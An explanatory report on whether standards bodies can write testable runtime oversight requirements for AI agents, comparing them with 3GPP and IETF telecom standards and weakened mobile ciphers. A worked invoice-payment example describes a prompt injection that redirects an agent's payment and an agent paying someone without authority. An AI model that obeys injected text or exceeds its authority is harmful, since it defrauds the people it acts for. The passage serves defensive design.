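# Whether industry standards bodies can set workable runtime safety requirements for AI agents

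## What standards bodies do and what a runtime requirement is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, with limited human direction at each step. A standards body publishes agreed technical specifications, such as those that let a phone from one manufacturer work on a network built by another. Governments are now turning to standards bodies, and to the companies whose engineers fill their committees, for rules on overseeing agents. It is an open question whether these bodies can write rules that apply while an agent is running, that an outsider can check, and that companies will follow.

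AI agents are already in use, but the rules for them are still being drafted. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which lists agents that work alone for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop for goods. NIST wants "industry-led" standards for them, partly to build public trust and keep the United States ahead in the technology. In July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations' digital agency, launched a focus group on keeping agents identifiable, accountable and under human control. Such a group gathers experts before any formal standard exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets broad duties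 for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the detailed rulemaking to private standard-setters, as Hennessy and Mügge describe in *European standardization in flux*.

Most existing AI standards address the organisation and have little to do with the running system. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how a company should manage its AI. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) notes that such frameworks do not specify where software should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe action, or what evidence it must keep so that someone can replay a disputed action. Koch (2026) argues in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that a company can satisfy such a framework while the agent it has deployed lacks meaningful controls.

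### An agent that pays an invoice

The definition of an agent is fairly stable across official documents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes a system made up of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and a range of actions to choose from. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, uses almost the same wording, but with "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI". The split between model and scaffolding matters for oversight because nobody can fully predict what the model will try next, but the scaffolding is ordinary software, and an engineer can put a check at the point where the agent's decision becomes a call to an outside tool.

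Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for €8,000 arrives by email. The agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order and calls the bank's payment tool.

The bank's software first has to identify who or what is making a request. If an agent uses an employee's password, the software cannot tell it apart from the employee. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents their own identities and linking each one to the person it acts for. The next step is to set what the agent may do. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting software limited access, the company's server can issue the agent a token, a digital credential that carries its permissions, and the payment tool can refuse any call the token does not cover. A careful company would allow this agent only to pay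 approved suppliers, following the principle that security engineers call least privilege.

The agent's actions must leave a record. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an advisory from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that calls for a durable record of what an agent did and under whose authority. For the invoice, the record would include the tool the agent called, the amount, the payee, the result and the rule that allowed the payment. A large payment may also need a person's approval, so the software holds the transfer until a named employee accepts it. Someone must also be able to stop the agent halfway through a run of bad payments. NIST, NSA and CISA ask for mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity".

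Each of these is an oversight mechanism, a technical means for people to identify, limit, observe, approve or stop an agent's actions. A runtime requirement governs what a system does, records or allows while it is operating, rather than how its makers built or trained it. For example, "The system shall hold any payment above €5,000 until a named person approves it" is a runtime requirement, but "The developer shall document the training data" is not.

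Koch gives a useful way to write such a rule out in full, as a list of seven elements:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here *a* is whoever acts (the agent, on behalf of the accounts department), *x* is the type of action (a payment), *r* is the resource it touches (the company's bank account), and φ is the condition (the amount exceeds €5,000). δ is the software's decision, which can be to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log; in this case it escalates to a person. ε is the evidence the software must leave, such as an approval record with the approver's name and the time, and *o* is the person accountable for the rule. The €5,000 figure comes from Koch's example of a purchasing agent, and Koch notes that no ISO or NIST document sets it. Koch uses the term "runtime guardrail" only for controls that intervene in an action, whereas the definition of a runtime requirement above also covers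 duties to record.

Some duties do not fit the form of a runtime requirement. In the same example, the company also wants its ranking of suppliers to remain fair and open to challenge. Koch sees no safe way to turn that into a check that software runs before each action, and leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review.

The payment can also go wrong in two ways that look identical on the bank statement. The agent might, without being instructed to, pay someone it had no authority to pay. NIST, NSA and CISA call that a control incident and give unauthorised financial transactions as one example. Or a fraudster might use prompt injection, hiding text in the invoice that tells the agent to send the money elsewhere. The agencies treat the resulting payment as an instructed action, so they do not count the injection as a control incident. An approval step catches both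 if the approver checks the payment. This is part of the appeal of writing requirements about actions, which apply whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour.

### The kinds of standards body

At most standards bodies, a technical committee of experts, usually sent by companies or national delegations, negotiates a document's scope, definitions and content line by line. The bodies differ more in where their authority comes from than in how they work. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) distinguishes three sources of standards. Formal standards organisations are recognised by governments, while industry-led consortia are not. A single company can also publish a specification and promote it alone, as the AI developer Anthropic did in 2024 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now the most widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools.

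| Body | Kind | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (International Organization for Standardization and International Electrotechnical Commission) | Formal, international | Standards across industry, including AI management and risk |
| ITU | Formal, part of the United Nations | Telecom standards; early work on agents |
| CEN-CENELEC (the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation) | Formal, with EU recognition | European standards, including those for the AI Act |
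| ETSI (European Telecommunications Standards Institute) | Formal, with EU recognition | Telecom, interception and AI security standards |
| 3GPP | Partnership of regional standards bodies, ETSI among them | Specifications for mobile networks from 3G to 6G |
| IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) | Consortium | Most internet protocols |
| NIST | US government agency | Mostly guidance |

Recognition can give a standards body's work legal effect. An EU regulation of 2012 names CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the organisations responsible for harmonised standards, and products that meet these standards can be presumed to comply with EU law. The IETF, by contrast, has no national delegations or government seats, and it expects proposals to come with working software.

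NIST does not fit the division because it is part of the US Department of Commerce. It can convene companies, fund research and publish advice, but its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises only "voluntary guidelines" to inform standards that industry will write. The ten practices in the October document are voluntary too. Industry seems content with that role. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters saw a place for government in offering guidance, helping companies share information and promoting standards. Interest is high, with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues drawing more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

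### Shall, should and may

The verb in a standard's sentence determines whether the sentence is binding. The ISO/IEC drafting directives (ISO/IEC, 2021) reserve "shall" for requirements, and a product that departs from a "shall" cannot claim to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the committee prefers without excluding others, and "may" gives permission. The IETF's conventions are similar. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, allows an engineer to ignore a "should" for valid reasons, after weighing the full implications, and calls a "may" item "truly optional". The conventions differ on "must", which means the same as "shall" in an IETF document but in an ISO/IEC document refers only to something outside the standard, such as a national law or a law of nature.

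If a standard says the invoice agent *shall* hold payments above a threshold, a product without that feature fails to conform, but if it says *should*, the manufacturer can leave the feature out, give a reason and still conform. A committee that cannot agree on "shall" can easily compromise on "should", and a reader who skims the finished standard may not notice the difference.

ISO/IEC also require that whatever follows a "shall" be objectively verifiable, which rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A standard may specify a product's reliability only if a known test can confirm the claim in a reasonably short time. These rules exclude much of what people would most like to require of an agent. A standard could not say "the agent shall be trustworthy", and it could say "the agent shall not make harmful payments" only after someone had defined "harmful" and devised a test.

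The directives also favour performance requirements over design requirements. In their example, a standard should specify how much load a table must bear and how stable it must be, not that it must have four wooden legs. For agents, this favours "the system shall halt all payments within a stated time of a stop command" over a rule that names a particular piece of software. ISO/IEC acknowledge that performance requirements can lead to long and costly tests.

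### How a voluntary standard gains force

A "shall" in a standard binds only those who choose to claim conformance. ISO/IEC say that a standard imposes no obligation by itself, but that legislation or a contract can create one by referring to the standard.

Legislation can give standards force indirectly. The EU does this through its harmonised standards, and the 1994 US wiretapping law, CALEA, treats a carrier that follows a recognised industry standard as meeting its legal duty. Contracts can do the same on a smaller scale. A bank can refuse to connect any agent whose supplier does not conform to a named standard, and a government can set the same condition for everything it buys. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to join the US work on agents early, before the resulting standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

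Network effects can spread a protocol without any authority requiring it. The more tools accept a protocol, the more an agent gains by using it and the harder it is to do without. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this gives whoever controls the specification a good deal of power without any formal office. Network effects can also defeat a standard that has official backing. In the 1980s ISO and the ITU's telephone and telegraph committee, now its standardisation arm, developed a set of network protocols called Open Systems Interconnection, with the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer makers. Reconciling so many interests made the specifications enormously complex and hard to implement. Universities and research laboratories were already running TCP/IP, the rival protocols that now carry the internet. By the early 1990s many of the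 ISO committees were organising their work by email that ran over TCP/IP, and the US and European mandates for the official protocols faded away.

That episode is a reason not to assume that mandates work. But network effects help spread standards that let systems connect, and an approval step slows an agent down without helping it connect to anything. Oversight requirements will therefore probably depend more on law and contracts than the protocols do.

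### What makes a requirement workable

A runtime requirement can appear in a respected standard and still achieve nothing. A workable one passes four tests.

- **Someone can test it.** There is a defined procedure, and two competent testers who follow it on the same product reach the same verdict. For the payment threshold this is easy: send a payment of €5,001 and see whether it waits.
- **Operators switch it on in practice.** A standard can oblige a manufacturer to include a feature and leave the buyer free to disable it. An approval step that the accounts department turns off in the first busy week protects nobody.
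- **It arrives, and changes, in time.** Under ISO/IEC rules in force since October 2026, a project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, according to 濱岡 (2026), in *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, a briefing for the Japanese Standards Association. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, about 15 months after the protocol's release. Guidance can move faster than a formal standard. NIST's cybersecurity centre has dropped the fixed comment period for its agent identity project and, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains, now reviews feedback on a rolling basis.
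- **It does not create a danger as large as the one it addresses.** A log that lets an auditor replay every payment also collects bank details and contract terms in one place. A stop command that works for the finance director works equally well for a thief with the finance director's credentials.

The tests can conflict. A narrow requirement is easier to check and quicker to agree on, but it may miss the behaviour that caused concern. A detailed log provides better evidence, but it is also more attractive to attackers.

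This report compares AI agents with telecoms because telecoms standards bodies have dealt with all four problems for decades. Their requirements apply to running networks and cover encryption, interception for police, locating emergency callers and authenticating caller numbers. Private companies build and run the networks, governments want things from those companies that customers will not always pay for, and enough time has passed to see what operators switched on and what intruders exploited. Bucknall and colleagues draw their lessons from internet protocols instead. That history is highly relevant to security and to who controls a protocol, but less so to oversight that governments demand, since governments have no formal role in the IETF. The telecoms comparison is also limited because a country has only a handful of mobile network operators, which can usually lose their licences, whereas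 almost any company with access to a model and a payment tool can run an agent.

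## How a requirement enters a telecom standard and how long it takes

3GPP writes the specifications for mobile networks and assigns security to a working group called SA3. According to Ericsson's *Designing 6G security*, SA3 defines the security architecture and protocols that protect devices, networks and users. A subgroup, SA3-LI, works on lawful interception, a network's built-in ability to deliver a target's communications to authorities with legal authorisation. Rizzo's *Lawful Interception in mobile networks* (2022) explains that SA3-LI's standards give operators the technical means to comply, but national law decides which parts apply in each country. SA3-LI's work on interception for 5G took two years, from March 2017 to March 2019.

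### From a study to a protocol

A requirement starts as a work item, a short document that sets out the scope, schedule and intended output. Under 3GPP's working procedures, at least four members must support the work item by name, and 3GPP expects them to do the drafting. A government agency or small company therefore needs three other members that can spare engineers for the work. If a work item makes no progress for about six months, the plenary (the quarterly meeting that approves all documents) considers stopping it.

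The members often begin with a study, which produces a non-binding technical report on problems and possible solutions. The binding text follows in three stages. 3GPP's *Releases* defines stage 1 as a description of the service from the user's point of view, stage 2 as an abstract architecture, and stage 3 as the detailed protocol. For interception, stage 1 covers what the authorities must be able to receive. Stage 2 places a "point of interception" in the network to pick out the target's communications, and a second function to pass them on to the police. Stage 3 defines each field of the messages between the two. Some protocols also need test specifications, which 3GPP regards as effectively a fourth stage.

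3GPP opened all the 5G interception documents on 15 March 2017. Its plenary put *Lawful Interception requirements* under change control in June 2018, after which any change needed a formal request. *Lawful Interception (LI) architecture and functions* followed in December 2018, and *Security; Protocol and procedures for Lawful Interception (LI); Stage 3* in March 2019. *Study on Lawful Interception (LI) service in 5G* should have come first, but it is still listed as a draft, and the specifications seem to have overtaken it.

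3GPP's regional partners still had to publish the specification as their own. 3GPP is not a legal entity, and its specifications have no legal standing until the partners do this, according to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026). ETSI published *Security; Protocol and procedures for Lawful Interception (LI); Stage 3* (2019) in April, only a month after 3GPP's approval.

The first corrections came in June. According to the change history in 3GPP's *Protocol and procedures for Lawful Interception (LI)*, one added a missing trigger for starting an interception when a data session was already established. 3GPP had missed this fairly basic case in two years of work, but fixed it within three months.

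### Releases and the 6G timetable

3GPP groups its specifications into dated releases so that manufacturers have a stable version to build to. Once it freezes a release, nobody can add functions to it, and a proposal that misses the freeze normally waits for the next release. 3GPP froze Release 15, the first with 5G, in March 2019. Release 16 followed in July 2020, Release 17 in March 2022, Release 18 in March 2024 and Release 19 in September 2025, so the gap between freezes has ranged from about 15 to 24 months. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) lists March 2027 for the protocol freeze of that release's 5G part and June 2027 for its final code.

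A release can still change after it is frozen. 3GPP expects a considerable number of corrections for at least two years after a release's end date. 3GPP (2024) issued a new version of the Release 15 interception architecture in September 2024, more than five years after that release froze.

6G is now following the same process. Release 20 contains only 6G studies, and the first binding specifications will come in Release 21. SA3-LI began its 6G work in September 2025, and the first draft of 3GPP's *Study on Lawful Interception for 6G* (2026) is dated January 2026. It covers interception at the edge of the network, the move to quantum-resistant cryptography, and how new 6G services, including AI, affect what operators can intercept. The wider security study started at about the same time. An early draft appeared in October 2025 (3GPP, 2025), and 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System*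 (2026) had reached version 0.3.0 by February. GSMA's *6G Progress Report* (2026) says 3GPP approved its first official 6G work item at a plenary in Fukuoka early in 2026. 6GWorld's *3GPP in Fukuoka* reports that a draft of the system requirements was visible by then.

| Step | 5G interception | 6G |
|---|---|---|
| Interception work begins | March 2017 | September 2025 |
| Requirements | June 2018 | In draft, early 2026 |
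| Architecture | December 2018 | June 2028 (planned) |
| Protocols | March 2019 | December 2028 (planned) |
| Protocol details stable | June 2019 | March 2029 (planned) |

The planned 6G dates cover the whole system. If the work on interception follows them, it will take about three and a half years, compared with a little over two for 5G. Qualcomm (2026) also gives March 2029 as the end date. The schedule could slip because the plenary could not agree in June 2026 on how operators should migrate from 5G and put off the decision until September. Operators had wanted the question settled for over a year.

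### What one objector can do

3GPP decides by consensus where it can. It defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This need not mean unanimity. If consensus fails, the chair of a working group or plenary can call a vote, which needs 71% of the votes cast to pass. One corporate group can cast up to 16 votes through its memberships. Subgroups have to work by consensus.

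If a small minority objects, the chair can declare a "working agreement", and the majority carries on as if the matter were settled. Any member can force a vote by challenging the agreement up to a week before the next eligible meeting. If the agreement gets less than 71% of the vote, the group must undo all the work based on it.

In practice, much depends on whether anyone presses an objection. 3GPP's *Meeting Report for TSG SA WG3 meeting*, which covers SA3's week in Dallas in November 2025, records one objection that succeeded and one that failed. Ericsson had proposed a correction concerning interception and the data channels that can accompany a call. The group agreed on the technical content, but Nokia wanted to check first that it matched another group's work. Ericsson said there was no mismatch, but SA3 dropped the correction at that meeting. Huawei objected to a diagram in a specification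 on security events and asked for an editor's note. Thirteen other participants opposed the note, and SA3 approved the document.

A third dispute arose when another group asked SA3 about user consent when networks collect data from phones to train AI models. SA3's chair proposed a statement that authorisation for data processing inherent in the service currently rests on arrangements between operator and subscriber, such as contracts. Seventeen participants supported it, and Apple, Xiaomi, Vivo and OPPO objected. The same split in a formal vote, 81% in favour, would have passed the statement, but this was only a show of hands. The chair then suggested replying that there was no consensus, but Orange rejected that. SA3 ended the week without sending an answer.

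A single company cannot block a requirement forever, but it can often delay it by a meeting, and a few such delays can make the requirement miss a release. The risk is greatest for requirements that most members support only mildly, and oversight features could easily be among them.

Corrections move much faster than new features. At the Dallas meeting, SA3 agreed a fix from Motorola Solutions for an error in a message structure and applied it to every release from 14 to 19 at the same time. *Inside one plenary*, an independent guide to the June 2026 plenary in Singapore, counts 689 change requests. Because plenaries are quarterly, an uncontroversial fix can be approved in a few months.

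Frequent revision makes a standard harder for engineers to implement. The 6G interception study reports that SA3-LI's practice can leave 15 versions of the message definitions available for deployment, with small errors that are not clearly documented. The draft proposes a single final version per release, but acknowledges that nobody could then implement any part of the specification before the freeze, even parts that had long been stable.

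### Working code and the failure of OSI

The IETF, which writes most internet protocols, has no formal voting. The computer scientist David Clark summed up its approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". *The IETF, and reading the record* describes rough consensus as a judgement about whether the group has answered the objections, not a count of the people on each side. Working groups sometimes hum to show support because a show of hands looks too much like a vote. One engineer with a sound technical objection can therefore hold up a majority that has no answer to it. By contrast, 3GPP counts silence during an email decision as agreement.

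"Running code" is the working software that must accompany a proposal. It shows engineers early whether the design works, and they revise the design as they test and deploy it. In Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the official programme that lost to TCP/IP, national delegations instead spent years negotiating complete formal specifications before anyone had implemented them.

Writing the standard before implementing it helps explain OSI's complexity. A committee can often settle a dispute by including what each side wants, and with no implementation to test against, the problems this caused stayed hidden. Meanwhile TCP/IP kept gaining users, and it could not realistically be displaced after the World Wide Web took off in 1993, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Parts of OSI survived, most notably the X.509 certificate format, which internet security still relies on.

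Formal committees can produce standards that work. 3GPP, like OSI, specifies systems years before they go into service, through long negotiations between companies with opposed interests, and its networks work. The manufacturers and operators who negotiate its specifications are mostly the ones who will build and buy the equipment, and they have no rival system already in use to turn to. OSI did have such a rival, so each year of delay made its position worse.

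### Does commercial conflict cause the delay?

The IETF also slowed down once money was at stake. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied this in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), using IETF records from 1993 to 2003, the decade in which the internet became a business. In Simcoe's model, all committee members would benefit from a standard, but each prefers the one that suits its own technology. They hold out for that one, and do so for longer when more depends on the choice.

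To test this, Simcoe compared two kinds of IETF document. Standards-track documents carry the organisation's endorsement, so companies have a reason to fight over them. The others go through a similar process without that endorsement. Simcoe measured commercial conflict by the share of participants who came from companies. Time to consensus on standards-track documents grew over the decade, and Simcoe links the slowdown to the rise in that share. The other documents serve as a check, since a general increase in technical difficulty or workload should have slowed them too.

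The measure is indirect. Companies may send more engineers to problems that are valuable and hard, and hard problems take longer anyway. Comparing document types reduces this concern but does not quite remove it. Still, the finding fits the Dallas dispute over consent, where operators and phone makers were largely on opposite sides and more engineering would not have settled the disagreement.

### Agreeing, building and deploying

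Complaints about slow standards are now common in AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, who said that ISO/IEC took far too long, four to five years, to produce its AI risk management standard. The European standards for the AI Act are also late.

Slow agreement helps only if the companies negotiating a requirement will also implement it, and if they don't adopt something else in the meantime. Its defenders usually argue that companies that have already fought over a requirement are more likely to build it, and to build it compatibly. 3GPP's record supports this up to a point. But OSI was also slow and inclusive, and it was not widely adopted even with government backing.

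Complaints about delay can refer to different stages. Ericsson separates standardisation from development, deployment and operations, which have different timelines. The two years for 5G interception covered only the time to reach agreement. Development can overlap with standardisation. According to IEEE ComSoc, Qualcomm's chief executive expects "pre-commercial" 6G devices by 2028, before the final freeze. Test specifications can lag well behind a release, so products may include a feature before there is an agreed way to check it.

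Deployment depends mostly on who can force the change. The US researchers behind TCP/IP published its specifications in September 1981, and the ARPANET, the military-funded network from which the internet grew, had switched over completely by January 1983. That took 16 months on a small network where the old protocol could be turned off. A public mobile network must keep serving older phones and equipment. Ericsson notes that this backward compatibility limits radical improvements within a generation, and that a chance to rethink the design comes about once a decade. A law can set a deployment date, as CALEA did for interception by US carriers, but it does not remove the older equipment already in use.

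For AI agents, reaching agreement would probably account for most of the delay, because a supplier can often add an approval step or a new log field to its software in days or weeks, with no masts or handsets to replace. A committee that took two years to agree would be writing for products that had changed many times since it started. Systems already in use can still slow adoption, however. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a secure protocol introduced late has to compete with insecure ones already in wide use, and that each company may see little benefit in switching until the others do.

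## Who shapes the text: manufacturers, operators and governments

Standards bodies rarely pay the engineers who write their standards, so employers cover the salaries and travel. These expenses are high at 3GPP. Its 2026 calendar lists six working group meetings for an engineer who follows the security group SA3, two in Prague and one each in India, Malta, China and Calgary. A company that also wants to attend the final approval of standards must send someone to four plenaries, in Fukuoka, Singapore, Madrid and Boston.

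Attendance also brings voting rights. A 3GPP member gains a vote by sending someone to two meetings and loses it after missing three in a row (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, 2015). A small company or a regulator that attends only when its own subject is on the agenda may therefore have no vote on it.

The IETF has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists. But technology companies employ people to contribute full-time, nominally as individuals. Bucknall and colleagues note that some critics call this corporate capture. Others complain that a confrontational working style keeps non-profit organisations out.

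### Who writes the proposals

Members of 3GPP propose text and changes in documents called contributions. Baron and colleagues, two of whom worked for the chipmaker Qualcomm, collected 301,316 of them from the meeting records for 2005 to 2013. Of the companies that attended, nine (2%) submitted 60% of the contributions and a third submitted none.

Later counts are similar. *Understanding the Difference Between Participants and Contributors in a Standard-Development Process* (Casaccia, Petrovčič and Vuong, 2024), also from Qualcomm, attributes 54% of contributions between 2016 and October 2023 to six companies: Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE. No other company wrote more than 3%, and over 300 of about 550 member companies wrote none. For the first two 5G releases, the consultancy Strategy Analytics attributed more than 78% of the papers to 13 companies (MacTech, 2020). The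 same 13 led 77% of the work items and studies, and the lead company usually supplies the editor who turns the group's decisions into text.

The six largest contributors all sell network equipment, chips or phones. Network operators and government agencies are among the largest groups in 3GPP by number of members, but none of them submits nearly as many written proposals as those six. They probably influence the text more by reviewing and objecting to other people's proposals and, in the operators' case, by deciding what to buy.

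A small number of companies also write more of the text as it becomes more detailed. In Baron and colleagues' data, the ten most active companies wrote 47% of contributions in the group that sets service requirements, 71% in SA3, and 79% in one of the groups that write core network protocols. An outsider therefore has the best chance of being heard at the start, when the group is deciding what the network should do, but whether a feature works well depends on the later documents.

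Authorship at the IETF is concentrated too. *The Web We Weave*, by Khare, Karan and colleagues, analysed about 2.1 million emails from 2000 to 2019 and mapped who replied to whom. It ranked people by how often they lay on the shortest path between two others, a standard measure of influence. From 2010 to 2019, the top tenth by this measure wrote between 32% and 42% of all drafts, depending on the year. These were the best-connected people on the mailing lists, not necessarily the most prolific authors.

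Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper employed 253 of the 915 most influential authors in 2015 to 2019, according to Khare and colleagues' ranking of co-authors. Working groups were also more likely to adopt a draft with a Cisco author, after allowing for the other features the study measured, although its model predicted adoption only moderately well. The study found that influence had spread out somewhat over the two decades it covered. However, the IETF's *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026), a set of research slides with data up to 2023, describes an internet standards community that is shrinking and producing fewer documents.

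### What a chair can do

A working group's chair decides which contributions the group will discuss and judges whether it has reached consensus. Deciding what to discuss gives chairs considerable power at 3GPP. Baron and colleagues found that 7% of contributions were rejected or withdrawn, while groups never discussed another 15%, usually for lack of time. A company can resubmit a proposal that the group did not reach, but the proposal is delayed by a meeting.

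3GPP's members elect chairs by secret ballot for two-year terms. After the 2025 elections, the six largest contributors held 8 of the 18 chairs, including three held by Samsung. Deutsche Telekom, China Mobile and China Mobile's design institute held three more, and no government agency held any. According to 3GPP's list of officials, every chair of SA3 since 2015 has come from a manufacturer: NEC, Ericsson, Nokia and now Samsung.

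Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, examined whether people become chairs because of their personal attributes or their employers. Using more than 310,000 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF, they found that experience and expertise mattered most at both. Working for a leading company helped significantly at the IETF, where people nominally speak for themselves, but not at 3GPP, where they openly represent employers. The research centre behind the study received money from Qualcomm and Intel, among others. The study also provides little evidence about what chairs do once appointed.

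A few committee chairs have been accused of misusing their position. In 2011 TruePosition, a US company with a technology for locating emergency callers, sued Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent, alleging that their employees had used their positions as 3GPP chairs to keep its technology out of the 4G standard. The case ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegation. In an older case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held a standards body liable. Officers of the society's boiler safety committee, one of them employed by the dominant manufacturer, had produced an interpretation of its code that made a rival's safety device look dangerous.

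The Dallas dispute over user consent is a small counterexample. SA3's chair, a Samsung employee, proposed a statement that four other phone makers opposed. But Samsung also sells network equipment, so its interest was not clear-cut.

### Where the patents are

A standard-essential patent covers something that every product following the standard must use, so its owner can collect royalties from the whole industry. Two 3GPP groups that work on the radio link account for 93% of the patents that companies have declared essential to 5G, according to Casaccia and colleagues. They take this as a sign that the radio groups do the most research-intensive work. The figure also indicates where licensing income comes from, and Qualcomm earns a good deal of that income.

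Security work attracts much less of this money and attention. SA3, the 3GPP security group, accounted for 3% of the hours that delegates spent in 3GPP meetings from 2005 to 2014, while the group responsible for the physical radio link accounted for 18%. With less money at stake, fewer companies will hold up a safety requirement to get their own patent into it, but fewer will also send engineers to work on it, which gives the big equipment makers even more influence. IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023) reports that Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in both submitted and approved 5G contributions in several groups, including SA3.

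### Telling expertise from self-interest

These counts don't show whether a company writes a lot because of its expertise or to keep its costs down. A manufacturer that has built interception equipment knows which messages go missing when a phone changes networks, and a committee without that knowledge would write requirements nobody could implement. But the manufacturer also saves money if a "shall" (a requirement) becomes a "should" (a recommendation).

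Comparing successive drafts would help show whether suppliers are strengthening or weakening a requirement. Suppose a draft requires an agent's log to record who approved each payment, and a supplier proposes a change. If the new text lets the field record joint approval by two people, the requirement is at least as strong as before. If it makes the field optional, or removes the figure that a tester would measure, the requirement is weaker, whatever reason the supplier gave. The supplier's reason is also evidence, and others may be able to check it. For example, a supplier that says an approval check is too slow can publish its measurements, and a competitor can repeat them. It is also a good sign when a company supports a change that will cost it money.

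3GPP's public records would allow this kind of study. Baron and colleagues' database links more than 150,000 change requests to companies and shows whether a group accepted each one, but it doesn't record whether the change strengthened or weakened the requirement. Someone would have to read a sample of the requests and classify them, preferably without knowing which company had proposed each one.

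### Ciphers that governments wanted weak

Governments have also shaped standards in their own interest, and some of their pressure is public or becomes public later. In Defense One (2021), a speaker described how Lenovo, a Chinese company, was accused at home of being unpatriotic after backing a Qualcomm proposal for 5G. Lenovo's co-founder responded that Chinese companies should be united. The speaker said Lenovo changed its vote because of the backlash, but the votes took place in 2016 and the backlash came in 2018, so the anecdote is better evidence of the pressure on later votes.

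The more serious cases were secret. In the 1980s European engineers designed GSM, the second-generation mobile system, with an encryption algorithm called A5/1. Three people involved told the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* in 2014 that the British had pressed for weak encryption. One of them, Jan Arild Audestad, recalled that the original proposal was for a 128-bit key and that the British countered with 48. West Germany wanted something stronger because of East German eavesdropping. The compromise was a nominal 64-bit key in which ten bits were always zero, leaving 54 effective bits.

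The people in these discussions often had experience of both industry and government. Charles Brookson chaired the expert group on GSM's algorithms from 1986. He worked for British Telecom for twenty years, ran security at a mobile operator and then spent twelve years in a UK government department, according to his biography in *A Vision for Communications Security* (Brookson, Wayne and colleagues, 2024). His career shows how small the pool of experts was and why an outsider would have struggled to learn whose interests a design reflected, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

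Standards bodies later adopted several ciphers that were much weaker than they looked. The effective strength in the table is the number of bits an attacker must search. Each bit removed halves the work, so cutting a key from 80 bits to 32 makes the search about 280 trillion times easier.

| Cipher | What it protected | Nominal key | Effective strength | Designed | Weakness public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
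| A5/2 | GSM calls, export version | 64 bits | About 16 bits | 1989 | 1999 |
| GEA-1 | GPRS, early mobile data | 64 bits | 40 bits | 1998 | 2021 |
| TEA1 | TETRA, professional radio | 80 bits | 32 bits | Mid-1990s | 2023 |

A5/2 was the version of GSM encryption for countries that Western governments did not trust with A5/1. Researchers reconstructed the secret design in 1999 and broke it within weeks. In 2003 Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller showed that A5/2 also endangered people on networks that used the stronger A5/1. A phone used the same key for both algorithms, so an attacker posing as a base station could switch the phone to A5/2, recover the key in about a second, and decrypt conversations protected by A5/1. The industry began removing A5/2 from new phones in 2006.

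GEA-1 is the case in which researchers came closest to proving intent from the design alone. The cipher loads its 64-bit key into three registers. In 2021, Christof Beierle and colleagues found that two of these, which together hold 64 bits, could start in only 2⁴⁰ combinations. They then tried about a million random designs of the same type, and none was nearly as weak. An ETSI spokesperson told the news site *Motherboard* that the designers had followed export rules, which limited the cipher's strength. The rules were public, and the designers' brief said that the algorithm had to be exportable, but customers did not know that the 64-bit key gave them only 40 bits of protection. 3GPP's specifications had barred GEA-1 from new phones since 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found it in several models released years later.

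TETRA is an ETSI radio standard used by police, emergency services, railways and power companies. Manufacturers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see its encryption algorithms. The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio it had bought and announced in 2023 that TEA1, the version for wider export, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which an ordinary computer can search in about a minute. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and cited export controls. The chair of its TETRA committee had argued that keeping the algorithms secret was itself a form of protection, but in November 2023 ETSI announced that it would publish them all, including newer ones meant as replacements.

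These ciphers were weak because of export rules, but they stayed in use for so long because their designs were secret. A buyer who knew that TEA1 offered only 32 bits of security could have added another layer of encryption or chosen a different product. Conformance testing would not have helped, because it checks a product against its specification, and a radio that ran TEA1 as written would pass. Publishing a design lets people with no stake in the standard look for this kind of flaw, though it does not guarantee that the design is strong.

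### The banks and TLS 1.3

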